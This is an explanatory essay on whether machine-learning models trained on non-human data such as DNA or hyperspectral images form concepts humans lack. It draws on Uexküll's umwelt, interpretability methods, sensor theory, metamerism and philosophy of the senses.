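# Do AI systems trained on non-human data form non-human concepts? Umwelt, animal senses and machine representations

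## Umwelt, representation and concept: the terms of the question

Many machine-learning models now train on data that human senses do not provide, such as genomes, images that record light in hundreds of narrow bands, and the output of particle detectors or wearable sensors. Biologists have long studied a similar situation in animals, many of which respond to differences in the world that people do not perceive. The comparison raises two questions. Should we expect such models to group things in ways that no human perceiver does? If they do, could people learn those groupings?

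A camera stores each point in a photograph of a dog as red, green and blue values because the human eye has three types of cone cell. A vision model that receives those values gets roughly the colour differences a person at the scene would have seen. A stretch of the dog's DNA reaches a model as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the molecule's four bases. A person can read the letters, but no human sense organ responds to the order of bases in a cell, and one page of the string looks to a reader much like any other. A model trained on billions of such letters may still come to treat two stretches as alike and a third as different. Whether that grouping amounts to a concept, and to one that people lack, depends partly on the facts about the model and partly on what "concept" means.

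### The tick and its umwelt

The German word *Umwelt* ordinarily means environment. The Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave it a narrower sense in *Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere* ("Environment and Inner World of Animals", 1909). According to *Jakob Johann von Uexküll (1864–1944), Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere, 1909*, an entry in the online European history EGO, he clearly distinguished an organism's umwelt from its surroundings in that book. The umwelt is the part of the surroundings that the organism can perceive and act on, as it appears to that organism.

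Uexküll's best-known example comes from a short illustrated book of 1934, translated into English as both *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* and *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*. A female tick that has mated climbs to the tip of a twig and waits. She has no eyes and cannot hear. When a mammal passes below, she responds to the butyric acid that its skin glands give off, and lets go. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and climbs back up. If she lands on the animal, she runs about among the hairs until she reaches a warm patch of bare skin, bores in and drinks. When experimenters offered ticks other liquids through an artificial membrane, the ticks drank anything of the right temperature, and Uexküll concluded that they have no sense of taste. The tick does not distinguish blood from other warm liquids behind a membrane, although they differ chemically.

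Uexküll described such behaviour with what he called the functional circle (*Funktionskreis*). A property of the object, here the smell of butyric acid, acts on the animal's receptors and becomes a perception mark. The animal responds with a movement that changes the object or the animal's relation to it, which leaves an effect mark. The effect mark then ends the perception mark that set off the movement. In the tick, three circles follow one another. The smell makes her fall, and once she hits the hairs she responds to touch instead of smell. Touch makes her run about until warmth replaces it and she begins to bore. Perceiving and acting thus depend on each other, since each act determines what there is to perceive next.

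The umwelt therefore has two halves, which for Uexküll form one closed unit. The perception world (*Merkwelt*) is everything an animal perceives, and the effect world (*Wirkwelt*) is everything it brings about. *The institutional fate of Uexküll's umwelt theory at the University of Hamburg* explains that the link between them lies inside the animal, in what Uexküll called its inner world (*Innenwelt*). Researchers who study robots and other agents with bodies have adopted this scheme almost unchanged. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) identifies the functional circle with their field's sensorimotor loop and describes the umwelt as all aspects of the world that affect the agent and that the agent can affect.

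The surroundings are what an observer finds around the animal. A mammal's body has hundreds of effects on the air and the twigs. Three of them matter to the tick, and the observer can list the rest only because human senses and instruments detect them. Uexküll wrote that the animal's umwelt is "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", and that those surroundings are in turn the human umwelt. The contrast is therefore between two perceivers, the animal and the human describing it, and human perception has no claim to be complete.

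The image of a piece cut out can mislead, because it suggests that an animal with fewer senses has the human world with some parts missing. In the opening pages of the book, Uexküll has the reader imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow and then step inside one. Many of the meadow's colourful features vanish, but others "no longer belong together but appear in new relationships". A loss of detail would make human groupings coarser but leave them intact. New relationships among the remaining features would change the groupings themselves, and the question about models concerns this kind of change.

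Uexküll did not ask how butyric acid smells to the tick. He noted only that it serves the tick as a mark, and his example works without any claim about what being a tick feels like. A study of groupings in models can also leave experience aside. Uexküll insisted, against the physiologists of his time, that an animal is a subject and not a mere machine, so he would hardly have welcomed the extension of his term to software. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) extend it to neural networks in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, treating architecture, training data and learning objective as the counterparts of body and habitat. However, a model that receives data and never acts would lack half of the functional circle.

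### How a trained network comes to have embeddings and features

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative sum with zero (ReLU), and passes the new list to the next layer, which has its own weights. Training sets the weights. In one common procedure for a DNA model, a program hides one letter of a sequence and the network outputs a probability for each of the four possible letters. The hidden letter is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. The program scores the output as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true letter. A network that gives each letter 0.25 scores 2 bits, and one that gives the true letter 0.9 scores about 0.15. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction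 that lowers the score, and repeats the procedure over a very large number of examples.

This training leads a network to group contexts, because it cannot store every context in a large body of data, and a stored list would be useless for contexts it did not contain. The score falls further if contexts with similar continuations produce similar numbers inside the network, because later layers can then treat them alike. The list of numbers by which a model represents one input is called an embedding. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, where the distance or angle between two points measures how similarly the model represents two inputs. A large network trained in this way on broad data and then used for many different tasks is called a foundation model.

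An embedding is one kind of representation. A representation is an internal state of a brain or a model that varies with some condition in the world or the data and that later processing uses. The definition includes later use because many states vary with something but have no further role.

In language models, a single number in an embedding usually does not stand for one thing. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) note in their paper *Position* that single units tend to respond to several different things at once. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction or a unit in a model's internal activity that responds to one kind of input pattern. According to a common hypothesis, called superposition, a network fits in more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, which works as long as few features are active on any one input.

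Researchers look for such things in two main ways. The first is to fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the model's activity. To test whether a language model's activity carries information about parts of speech, for example, a researcher collects the activity $x$ for many words that she has already sorted into nouns and others. She then fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the nouns and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on words it was not fitted to, the property can be read from $x$. Peng and colleagues report that parts of speech can be read with a linear transformation of this sort.

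A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. To show that, researchers have to alter the activity and watch the output. Anthropic, an AI company, found a direction in one of its language models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and by manipulating it produced a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers. A probe also needs labels supplied by a person, so it can detect only properties that someone has already thought of. This makes probes nearly useless for finding unfamiliar groupings, although they can show that a model trained on unfamiliar data has learned a familiar one.

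The sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which rewrites the first network's activity as a few active features out of many. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) the activity for one patch of an image is a list of 768 numbers, and the autoencoder turns it into a list of 8,192:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

A second set of weights then tries to rebuild the original list, $\hat{x}$, from $z$. In a standard form of the method, which Peng and colleagues set out, training minimises

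$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in $z$, which drives most of them to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ produces more zeros. The assumption is that a data set may involve many characteristics, while any single image or sentence involves few. To interpret an entry of $z$, researchers collect the inputs that give it a high value and look for what they have in common. One such feature from a language model responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French or Spanish, whether the text says "Byzantium" or "Eastern Roman Empire".

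*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls the directions this procedure finds "candidate" features. The caution is justified, because a strange-looking feature from a single run is weak evidence that the model groups things strangely. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared separate training runs and found that, of the 50 features ranked most important in one run, an average of 47 had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. They attribute this to a few enormous internal values in some models, which put up to 99.9% of all variation along a single line that each run rebuilds from different pieces. When they removed that line before training, the share of top features that recurred in a second run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. They also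 found that an autoencoder can account for 99.96% of the overall variation and still miss a third of the variation off that line. The aircraft autoencoder's score of 0.9978 on the same kind of measure therefore does not by itself prove that it kept what matters.

For properties that people can already name, sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler tools. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which a classifier fitted to the autoencoder's features did not beat one fitted directly to the model's activity. They attribute this to the information that any reconstruction loses. They think the method is useful for finding unknown concepts, but they use "unknown" to mean that researchers could not have said beforehand which concept they would find. The concept may be an ordinary one, such as "surprise", which a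 study of headlines found to predict clicks.

### When a grouping counts as a concept

The same paper defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and specifies each one with a description in ordinary language. This works well for headlines and speeches, but it would decide the question in advance for a model of DNA, because a grouping that no phrase describes could never qualify. A similar bias affects a common way of scoring features, in which a language model describes what a feature responds to and researchers check how well the description predicts the feature's values. A feature that tracks something real that nobody has a phrase for would score as badly as a feature that tracks nothing.

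For this question, it is more useful to define a concept by what its holder can do with it. A concept is a way of grouping things that its holder can reuse in new judgements, combine with other concepts and apply to things it does not currently perceive. Philosophers disagree about what else a concept requires, and some would include language. This definition leaves language out because requiring it would rule out concepts in animals and so prevent any comparison with them.

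A receptor response falls short of this because it occurs only while the stimulus is present and leads only to what the wiring behind it allows. A feature comes closer. The Byzantine feature groups sentences that share no words, and it may well be part of how a model holds a concept, but its response to the right inputs doesn't show whether the model can combine it with anything. A word is also distinct from a concept, because people can repeat it without knowing what it covers, and two people can use the same word for different groupings. A colleague of Uexküll's worked with dogs that had learned to sit on a particular chair at the command "Chair!". When the chair was gone and the command came again, the dogs looked for something else to sit on. The human word covers a type of furniture, but the dogs apparently connected the sound with anything that would do as a seat. They carried that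 grouping over to new objects, which is the first thing the definition requires.

A thermostat divides the states of a room into too cold and warm enough. It even has a crude functional circle, because the heat it switches on removes the condition that triggered it. But it has no concept of cold, because it uses this division only to control one switch and cannot combine "cold" with "damp", or apply "cold" to the house next door or to last night.

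A bee is a harder case. Bosch and colleagues point out that bees can see ultraviolet but not red, and that they see features of flowers that are invisible to people. The bee therefore has sensory access to ultraviolet, meaning that it can respond to differences in ultraviolet through a sense, without instruments or testimony. With that access alone, it meets no more of the conditions for having a concept than the thermostat does. If a bee that has learned to feed at one flower uses its ultraviolet markings to pick out flowers of a kind it has never visited, it meets the first condition to some degree. The other two conditions require experiments on what bees combine and what they can do about flowers that are out of sight, because the structure of the eye isn't evidence for either.

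The physicist, by contrast, cannot see ultraviolet light, but she can judge that an unfamiliar lamp emits it, combine the idea with those of dose and window glass to work out whether someone indoors will burn, and apply it to a star below the horizon. She meets all three conditions by relying on instruments and other people's reports instead of sight. Sensory access and a clear concept can therefore each occur without the other, so we cannot determine from a list of what a model's sensors detect alone which concepts the model has, or which ones people cannot have.

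Researchers can test a model for the three conditions by checking whether a feature still responds correctly to inputs unlike those in training, whether the output depends on that feature jointly with others, and whether the feature becomes active when the thing it tracks is absent from the input. Peng and colleagues describe work on language models that comes close to the third test, because it examines which concepts a model represents when it has written only the first line of a poem. An accurate probe doesn't establish any of the three conditions on its own, because it shows only that information can be read from the model, as room temperature can be read from the bend in a thermostat's metal strip.

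## What a sensor allows a learner to tell apart

A probe can find a property in a model's activity only if the data fed to the model contained some trace of that property. That data came from a sensor, and every sensor gives the same reading for many different states of the world. This limits what any learner that relies on the sensor, whether animal or machine, can tell apart.

### Sensors as partitions

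The roboticist LaValle, in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, a tutorial from 2009, models a sensor as a function $h: X \to Y$, where $X$ is the set of possible states of the world and $Y$ the set of readings. One of his examples is the sensor pad at the entrance to a parking garage. It gives one bit, car or no car, and it is usually right. It gives the same reading for a van and a sports car, and for a car moving fast or slowly. The states that produce a given reading $y$ form a class:

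$$h^{-1}(y) = \{x \in X : h(x) = y\}$$

Each state produces exactly one reading, so every state belongs to exactly one class, and the classes form a partition of $X$. A more reliable pad would still have only two classes, because the uncertainty comes from different states producing the same reading, not from errors.

One partition is finer than another if each of its classes fits inside a single class of the other. Suppose four people are near a doorway and a detector counts how many are in it. The detector has five classes, for zero to four people. A detector that also identified the people would have $2^4 = 16$ classes. The identities determine the count, so there is a function $g$ with $h_{count} = g \circ h_{identity}$. The reverse does not hold, because a count of two fits six different pairs of people.

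*On the Structure of Information* (2024) connects this ordering to David Blackwell's classical comparison of experiments, in which one experiment is more informative than another if it leads to lower expected losses for every loss function. A learner with the finer sensor therefore never has to do worse at any task, provided it can compute $g$, which LaValle warns may be impractical.

Most pairs of sensors cannot be ranked in this way. If we take a liver cell and a nerve cell from each of two women, the two liver cells look alike under a microscope, and so do the two nerve cells. A sequencing machine, which reads the order of the bases in DNA, groups the cells by woman instead, because nearly all the cells in one body carry almost the same DNA. Each device separates cells that the other groups together, so neither ranks above the other. Used together, they distinguish all four cells.

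If a model's sensor is finer than the human eye, the model receives enough information to make every distinction people make by sight, and more. If the sensor detects some differences the eye misses but misses others the eye detects, the model may be unable to make some human distinctions. For example, a model that receives only Anna's DNA sequence cannot tell which of her tissues the sample came from, however long it trains. In either case, the sensor determines only what the model could tell apart, and training may lead it to ignore most of those differences.

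Real instruments are often finer than human senses in one respect and coarser in another. A satellite camera with hundreds of wavelength bands separates spectra that look the same to a person, but one of its pixels may cover thirty metres of ground and blend a tree and a road that a person standing there would see separately.

Noise makes the classes for neighbouring readings overlap. In LaValle's example, a position sensor has a maximum error of $\epsilon$, so a reading of 5 could come from any position between $5-\epsilon$ and $5+\epsilon$. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (2021) extends the ordering of sensors to overlapping classes. When classes overlap, a learner may be unable to tell A from B or B from C but still be able to tell A from C, as happens with very similar shades of paint. The sharp classes of the basic theory are therefore an idealisation,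 though a useful one when the differences are large.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory expresses the same limit in numbers. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Let $X$ be the state of the world, $Y$ the sensor's reading and $Z$ anything computed from the reading, such as an embedding. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

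$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Processing a sensor's reading cannot yield more information about the world than the reading already contained, a result known as the data processing inequality.

If someone picks one of the four cells at random, two bits identify it, one for the woman and one for the tissue. The DNA sequence supplies only the first, so a network given only the sequence can't do better than chance on the tissue. But if a laboratory collected its samples unevenly, so that three quarters of Anna's were liver and three quarters of Maria's were nerve, the sequence would carry about 0.19 bits about the tissue. A network that answered "liver" for Anna and "nerve" for Maria would then be right three times out of four. It would have learned a pattern in how the samples were collected, and on a balanced set its accuracy would fall to chance.

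Similarly, networks that estimate a full spectrum from an ordinary colour photograph achieved very high scores in public competitions, although three numbers per pixel cannot determine a spectrum. Fu, Souza and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction*. One of their test scenes contains a real red pepper and a fake one, with red, green and blue values of (86, 21, 10) and (86, 21, 8) at two sample points. The measured spectra differ substantially in the red part of the range, but a leading network predicted almost the same spectrum for both peppers, and it matched neither measurement.

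Fu and colleagues then altered the spectra in a standard test set while keeping the colours the same. Every network they tested became much less accurate on the measures most sensitive to the shape of the spectrum. The networks had done well earlier because the test images resembled the training images, in which a given colour usually came with a given spectrum. Halving the training data had barely changed several networks' spectral accuracy, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that the images lacked variety. The altered spectra were artificial, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often such failures occur outdoors, but the pepper shows that they occur with real objects.

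In the same study, adding the slight blurring of a real lens sometimes let the networks tell apart spectra that had been indistinguishable. A lens blurs different wavelengths by different amounts, so two spectra that give the same colour at a point can leave different patterns around it. The blur changed the function $h$ and therefore the classes, but the inequality still holds for the new readings.

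### Univariance and metamers

The eye cannot tell some spectra apart because each photoreceptor produces only one quantity, its response to the light it absorbs. Wavelength affects how likely the receptor is to absorb a photon, but every absorbed photon has the same effect, whatever its wavelength. This is the principle of univariance, which *Color vision in insects* credits to the physiologist William Rushton.

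An eye with a single receptor type is colour-blind because it cannot distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in intensity. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* illustrates this with three lights of one wavelength each. One light is at the wavelength where the receptor is most sensitive. The other two lie on either side, where the receptor is half as sensitive, but they are twice as strong, so all three produce the same response.

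Most people have three types of cone, each with its own sensitivity curve, and their brains can compare the three responses. That recovers some information about wavelength but far from all of it. Suppose an instrument measures the light at one point in $N$ narrow bands and writes the result as a list of numbers $x$. If its bands cover the visible range closely enough, each cone's response is approximately a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, and the three responses together are

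$$c = Qx$$

where $Q$ is a table of weights with three rows and $N$ columns. The same three sums give an $N$-band model everything the cones register at that point, so at a single point the instrument is the finer sensor. Going the other way means solving three equations for $N$ unknowns. Garcia, Girard and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Biological Colours with Few and Many Sensors*, give the case of an ordinary camera and a spectrum measured every 10 nanometres from 400 to 710, which leaves 32 unknowns in three equations.

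Physically different lights that a sensor cannot tell apart are its metamers. To make one, take any list of changes $b$ for which $Qb = 0$ and add it to a spectrum. The cone responses stay the same:

$$Q(x + b) = Qx + Qb = Qx$$

Colour scientists call $b$ a metameric black because it adds nothing to the colour. Any such $b$ can be added to a spectrum as long as no band ends up with a negative amount of light. Because the three rows of $Q$ are linearly independent, the possible lists $b$ form a space of $N - 3$ dimensions. With 32 bands, that gives 29 dimensions of spectral difference that the eye cannot detect, and with 224 bands it gives 221. This count includes any bands outside the visible range, because their weights in $Q$ are all zero.

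### How many of those differences occur in nature

The figure of 221 overstates how much the eye misses. It counts every mathematically possible spectrum, including jagged ones that no known material produces. A surface's reflectance, the fraction of light it sends back at each wavelength, usually changes smoothly from one band to the next, so neighbouring bands carry much the same information.

Jozef Cohen showed in 1964 that mixtures of a few fixed curves could reproduce the reflectances of 150 chips from the Munsell collection of painted colour samples. In 1986 Laurence Maloney found a similar regularity in two large sets of measured surfaces. The number of curves mattered because some theories of colour vision work only if about three are enough. Later counts were higher. In a study of 1,257 Munsell chips, as many as eight were needed, and *Colour statistics of natural and man-made surfaces*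 puts the number at 6 to 12. If the cones supply three independent measurements of such a mixture, between three and nine dimensions remain hidden, far fewer than 221.

These counts are for visible light, and materials can behave differently at other wavelengths. *LINEAR-MODELS FOR SPECTRAL REFLECTANCE FUNCTIONS OVER THE MID-WAVE AND LONG-WAVE INFRARED* (1998) analysed 394 samples of natural and man-made materials in two ranges that the eye cannot detect. It found that describing reflectance takes more components in the long-wave infrared (8 to 12.5 micrometres) than in the mid-wave infrared, because materials have stronger spectral features in the long-wave range.

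Real metamers also seem to be rare, although how rare depends on which pairs one counts. In *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006) took images of 50 outdoor scenes in 33 wavelength bands and drew about 4.5 million pairs of points from each. Between one in a million and one in ten thousand of all pairs were indistinguishable to an observer under bluish daylight but distinguishable under yellowish daylight. Among the pairs that were indistinguishable under the bluish light, however, between 1 and 10 per cent could be distinguished under the yellowish light. The larger figure is the relevant one for someone choosing between two things that already look the same.

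Foster and colleagues measured how often a change of light would reveal a hidden difference to a person, so neither figure covers everything the eye misses. They did not count a pair as metameric if its spectra differed but it matched under both lights. Their images also stop at 720 nanometres, so the figures leave out differences in the infrared.

A later study, *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild* (Foster, 2025), used images taken at different times of the same day. Between 6 and over 60 per cent of the surface pairs that matched in colour at first mismatched later. Most of this came from moving shadows and the changing angle of the sun, so it is weak evidence of differences in material. It does show that an observer who waits gets more than one reading, which can separate surfaces that looked the same at first. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* reports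 that tilting an object has the same effect. It also shows that people differ in how finely they can distinguish surfaces by colour. In its simulations, about 6 pairs of surfaces in 100,000 were too close in colour for an observer with three cone types to tell apart, compared with 85 to 131 for observers missing one type.

Counting indistinguishable pairs also leaves out degrees of similarity, an objection that *Rethinking Colour Constancy* makes to the argument from rarity. A change of light can make similar-looking surfaces look more different and different-looking surfaces look more alike, whether or not any of them matched exactly. Embeddings also record degrees of similarity, so a model with many bands may rank the similarity of materials differently from a person, even where both can tell all of them apart.

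### A leaf and a green paint

Consider a leaf and a green paint that reflect the same fractions of blue, green and red light but different fractions of near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum:

| | Blue | Green | Red | Near infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Paint | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the two also match at the visible wavelengths between these bands, a person looking at flat samples side by side sees one colour. A camera with the fourth band separates them easily. People who study vegetation from aircraft and satellites often combine two of the bands into an index:

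$$\frac{NIR - red}{NIR + red}$$

For the leaf this is $(0.50 - 0.05)/(0.50 + 0.05) \approx 0.82$, and for the paint $(0.10 - 0.05)/(0.10 + 0.05) \approx 0.33$. Doubling both reflectances leaves the index unchanged, so it depends on the ratio between the bands, not on overall brightness. In LaValle's terms, the index is a function $g$ applied to the camera's reading. It is coarser than the reading because it gives the same value to surfaces that differ only in blue and green. A rule such as "above 0.6 is vegetation" reduces it further, to two classes.

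A model trained on four-band images could learn this grouping, which no person could learn by looking. But the difference is simple to state in words. The leaf reflects ten times as much near-infrared as red light, and the paint only twice as much. People worked out the index and use it without seeing near-infrared light, as the physicist does with ultraviolet. The number of hidden dimensions doesn't show how many of the hidden distinctions are this simple.

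The four-band model still receives blue, green and red, so it can also group the leaf with the paint as "green". A model with only a near-infrared camera would have no way to recover the leaf's colour and might group it with a white wall.

### When an input channel counts as a sense

*The Individuation of the Senses* (2015) separates two questions: what distinguishes a sense from other ways of receiving information, and what distinguishes one sense from another. Saying that the camera with the fourth band or a model of DNA has a new sense conflates the two.

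In 1962, the philosopher H. P. Grice set out four ways we might tell senses apart. The first two are the properties we perceive with them, such as colour or sound, and what the experience is like. The other two are the physical conditions that set them off and the organs and nerves involved. For an animal with unfamiliar senses, the experience is the hardest of these to investigate. Keeley (2013) mentions ultrasound perception in shad and infrared perception in vampire bats and snakes, and asks how we should think about such senses.

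Keeley's own answer, from 2002, follows the practice of neuroethologists, who study the nervous systems behind animals' natural behaviour. As Gray (2012) explains, Keeley drops the two criteria about perceived properties and experience and proposes a set meant to work for all animals. A sense needs a physical stimulus, an organ suitably connected to the nervous system, and an ability to behave differently in response to differences in the stimulus. The organ must also have evolved or developed to detect that stimulus, which excludes accidental sensitivities. A person can tell a charged nine-volt battery from a flat one by touching it to the tongue, but the tongue did not evolve to detect electricity, so people do not have an electric sense under these criteria.

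Keeley's proposal has critics. Pit vipers seem to have two kinds of organ for the same class of energy, and vampire bats may have one organ for two classes. Ross, in *Common sense about qualities and senses*, argues that Keeley has not shown that we can tell senses apart without referring to qualitative properties such as colours. If Ross is right, a list of a model's hardware cannot settle which senses it has, because we would also need to know whether it perceives any qualities at all. We can at least apply Keeley's conditions to a model, if we let an engineer's design stand in for evolution and a computer for the nervous system.

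By Keeley's criteria, hyperspectral imaging then counts as an extension of vision. The stimulus is light, engineers designed the camera to detect it, and a model connected to the camera can respond differently to different materials. The additional bands don't create a separate sense, just as detecting ultraviolet doesn't give a bee a second sense besides sight. But pit vipers detect infrared with pits that are separate from their eyes. Similarly, if a second device supplied the infrared bands, Keeley's criteria might count two senses even though the data were exactly the same.

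Particle detectors are more plausibly a new kind of sense. A "hit" records that a particle left energy at a certain place and time in a layer of the detector. No human organ evolved to register such events, and the detector was built only to do so. But the layers often work on different physical principles, so it is unclear whether they would count as one sense or several. A model that only reads stored files of hits is also less closely connected to the detector than an animal is to its eye.

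DNA sequences already fail on the first of the two questions, so they do not give a model a sense. The sequencing machine responds to molecules, often years before anyone trains a model, and the model receives a file of letters that somebody could equally have typed. The model is more like a person reading a report than a person smelling smoke, because nothing that could count as a stimulus acts on it.

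The classes do not match these verdicts. The sequence is not a sensory input, yet its partition loses some distinctions that people see and adds others that they don't, as with Anna's and Maria's cells. The hyperspectral camera merely extends a familiar sense, and at a single point it preserves every distinction the eye makes. Knowing which states of the world a model's data lump together is more useful for predicting the groupings it could form than knowing how many senses it has.

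## The argument from different senses to different concepts

A sensor's partition limits the groupings a model could form. It is tempting to go further and argue that a model with an unfamiliar sensor will have unfamiliar concepts:

1. A sensor fixes which differences in the world can reach a learner.
2. A learner comes to represent the differences that help its training objective.
3. So a model trained on non-human data represents differences that no human perceives.
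4. Humans lack concepts for differences they do not perceive.
5. So the model has concepts that humans lack.

Premise 1 is secure, since no processing can recover a difference that is missing from the sensor's reading. Premise 2 also has support. Bosch and colleagues point out that networks trained to recognise dog breeds detect different image features from networks trained to detect tumours, and that brains, too, discard information that does not matter for an animal's way of life.

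Premise 3 does not quite follow from the first two, because a learner's input can contain a difference that doesn't help with its task. The leaf and the green paint differ only in the near infrared, where the leaf reflects 50% of the light and the paint reflects 10%. If a network's only task is to name the colour a person would see, the infrared band never improves its score, so training does nothing to make the network represent the difference.

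Suppose instead that a program masks the infrared value at one point of the image, but not at its neighbours, and scores the network by the squared error of its guess. If leaf and paint are equally common, a network that treats them alike does best by guessing 0.30 every time, for an average error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. A network that uses the neighbouring infrared values to tell the surfaces apart can bring the error close to zero. Premise 3 therefore needs a further condition, that at least one hidden difference helps with the objective. Training a network to predict the data itself will usually meet this condition, because the data include the hidden differences.

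### Three readings of premise 4

Premise 4 is ambiguous because a distinction can be foreign to people in three ways. It is unperceived if people cannot sense it, unnamed if nobody has a concept of it yet (even if a word for it is available), and ungraspable if no human could acquire one.

Let $R$ be the set of distinctions the model represents, $U$ the unperceived ones, $N$ the unnamed ones and $G$ the ungraspable ones. Premise 3 claims that $R \cap U$ is not empty, and the conclusion claims that $R \cap N$ is not empty. Premise 4 would connect them if every unperceived distinction were also unnamed:

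$$U \subseteq N$$

The ultraviolet marks on flowers are a counterexample because they belong to $U$ but not to $N$. People cannot see the marks but can photograph them with a suitable camera, describe them and work out what they do for the plant.

Without premise 4, the argument still makes a strong case that a model can represent distinctions humans don't perceive. It gives no reason to expect a model to represent distinctions humans haven't named, including the subset they couldn't grasp. For 5 to be true, a feature that tracks something unnamed would also have to meet the three conditions for a concept.

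### How alike two groupings must be

Whether people "lack" one of a model's concepts depends on how closely two groupings must match to count as the same. Allen (2014) discusses this problem in animals in *Umwelt or Umwelten?*. Ethologists often remind one another that animals perceive and represent the world differently from humans, but Allen thinks it is possible, and perhaps unavoidable, to compare species within a common ontological framework, meaning one shared account of what kinds of things there are. For example, Allen notes that bats echolocate insects, "or a subset of them". The everyday category "insects" is good enough for some purposes, but for others researchers have to find out how the animal organises its own perceptions.

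A biologist can use the word "insect" to describe what bats eat, but has to test a bat to learn whether it treats a moth and a falling leaf as alike. Similarly, "forest" may describe a feature in a model of satellite images well enough for making a map, but leave out that the feature also responds to certain wet fields.

Allen also points out that even two animals of the same species, with quite simple nervous systems, almost certainly differ in how those systems connect to the environment. If every such difference produced a different concept, no two people would share any concepts, and 5 would hold for any pair of perceivers. The argument therefore needs a looser standard, by which two people with slightly different eyes share the concept of an insect, and evidence that the model's grouping does not meet that standard. A difference in sensors is not enough evidence. Bosch and colleagues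 observe that echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers carry very different information, yet all can indicate a solid obstacle.

### From unperceived to unnamed

The argument leads to unnamed distinctions only with the added premise that some of the hidden differences that help the model are ones people have not already identified with instruments or by reasoning. This premise is plausible for data that few people have studied, but it has to be shown case by case.

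Suppose a model trained on blood samples responds to a pattern in the lengths of DNA fragments that is associated with a disease. People don't perceive the lengths of DNA fragments, and if nobody has thought to compare them, the distinction also has no name. Researchers would have good evidence that the model uses a real, unnamed distinction if separately trained models responded to the same pattern, suppressing that response made the model's predictions worse, the pattern also appeared in patients from other hospitals, and specialists could not match it to any known marker.

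Once somebody works out that the patients' fragments tend to be shorter, specialists can use the idea immediately. They still don't perceive the distinction, but it now has a name. Whether a distinction belongs to the unnamed grade therefore depends on the time and the community. The marks on flowers, for example, belonged to it before anyone had recorded them in ultraviolet.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose similar tests for language models. They look for an internal structure that researchers can find again across contexts, that changes the model's behaviour when altered, and for which the usual methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account. They propose a research programme and do not claim to have found such a structure.

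Chess provides better evidence of concepts that were unnamed but learnable. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes work by Schut and colleagues on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts that human players did not seem to have from the program and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. Four people is a small sample, and Hewitt and colleagues explain that champions were the people most likely to be able to grasp such ideas. But the result shows that some people could learn these concepts, so the concepts were not ungraspable.

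The chess example also shows that $N$ is not contained in $U$. The grandmasters could see every piece on the board but lacked a way of grouping positions. An unfamiliar sensor is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have an unnamed concept.

### From unnamed to ungraspable

The ungraspable grade needs a much stronger premise, that no human could grasp some of the distinctions a model uses, whatever time, tools and teaching they had. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate machine concepts that people could understand with effort or a good explanation from "alien concepts", which cannot effectively be translated into human terms. They also propose a principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system within some class of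 complexity, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. They don't argue that either form is true, and they leave the class of complexity undefined, so the premise is neither established nor ruled out.

A pattern with no short description looks like the natural candidate for a non-human concept. Pierucci and colleagues point out that if part of a network has $N$ possible states, those states have $2^N$ yes-or-no properties, one for each subset of the states. Ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 states and so about $10^{308}$ properties. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about $10^{148}$ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost all of the properties have no description that short.

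This is weak support for ungraspable concepts in trained models. The count would be the same for ten neurons in a human brain if each were either on or off. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that most such properties are arbitrary cuts that the network never uses. A pattern with no regularity would be useless to a model too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that models generalise by exploiting structure in their data, and that structure makes a shorter description possible.

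An ungraspable concept would have to lie between these extremes, with enough structure for a network with billions of weights to learn it but too much detail for a person. For example, a risk score might add up 5,000 small contributions from different places in a genome. A doctor who understands weighted sums can have a computer calculate the score and then sort new patients correctly, but if she has only the result, she can connect little of it with the rest of what she knows. Whether she has grasped the distinction depends on how much help is allowed, and explanatory optimism explicitly allows memory devices and other cognitive tools.

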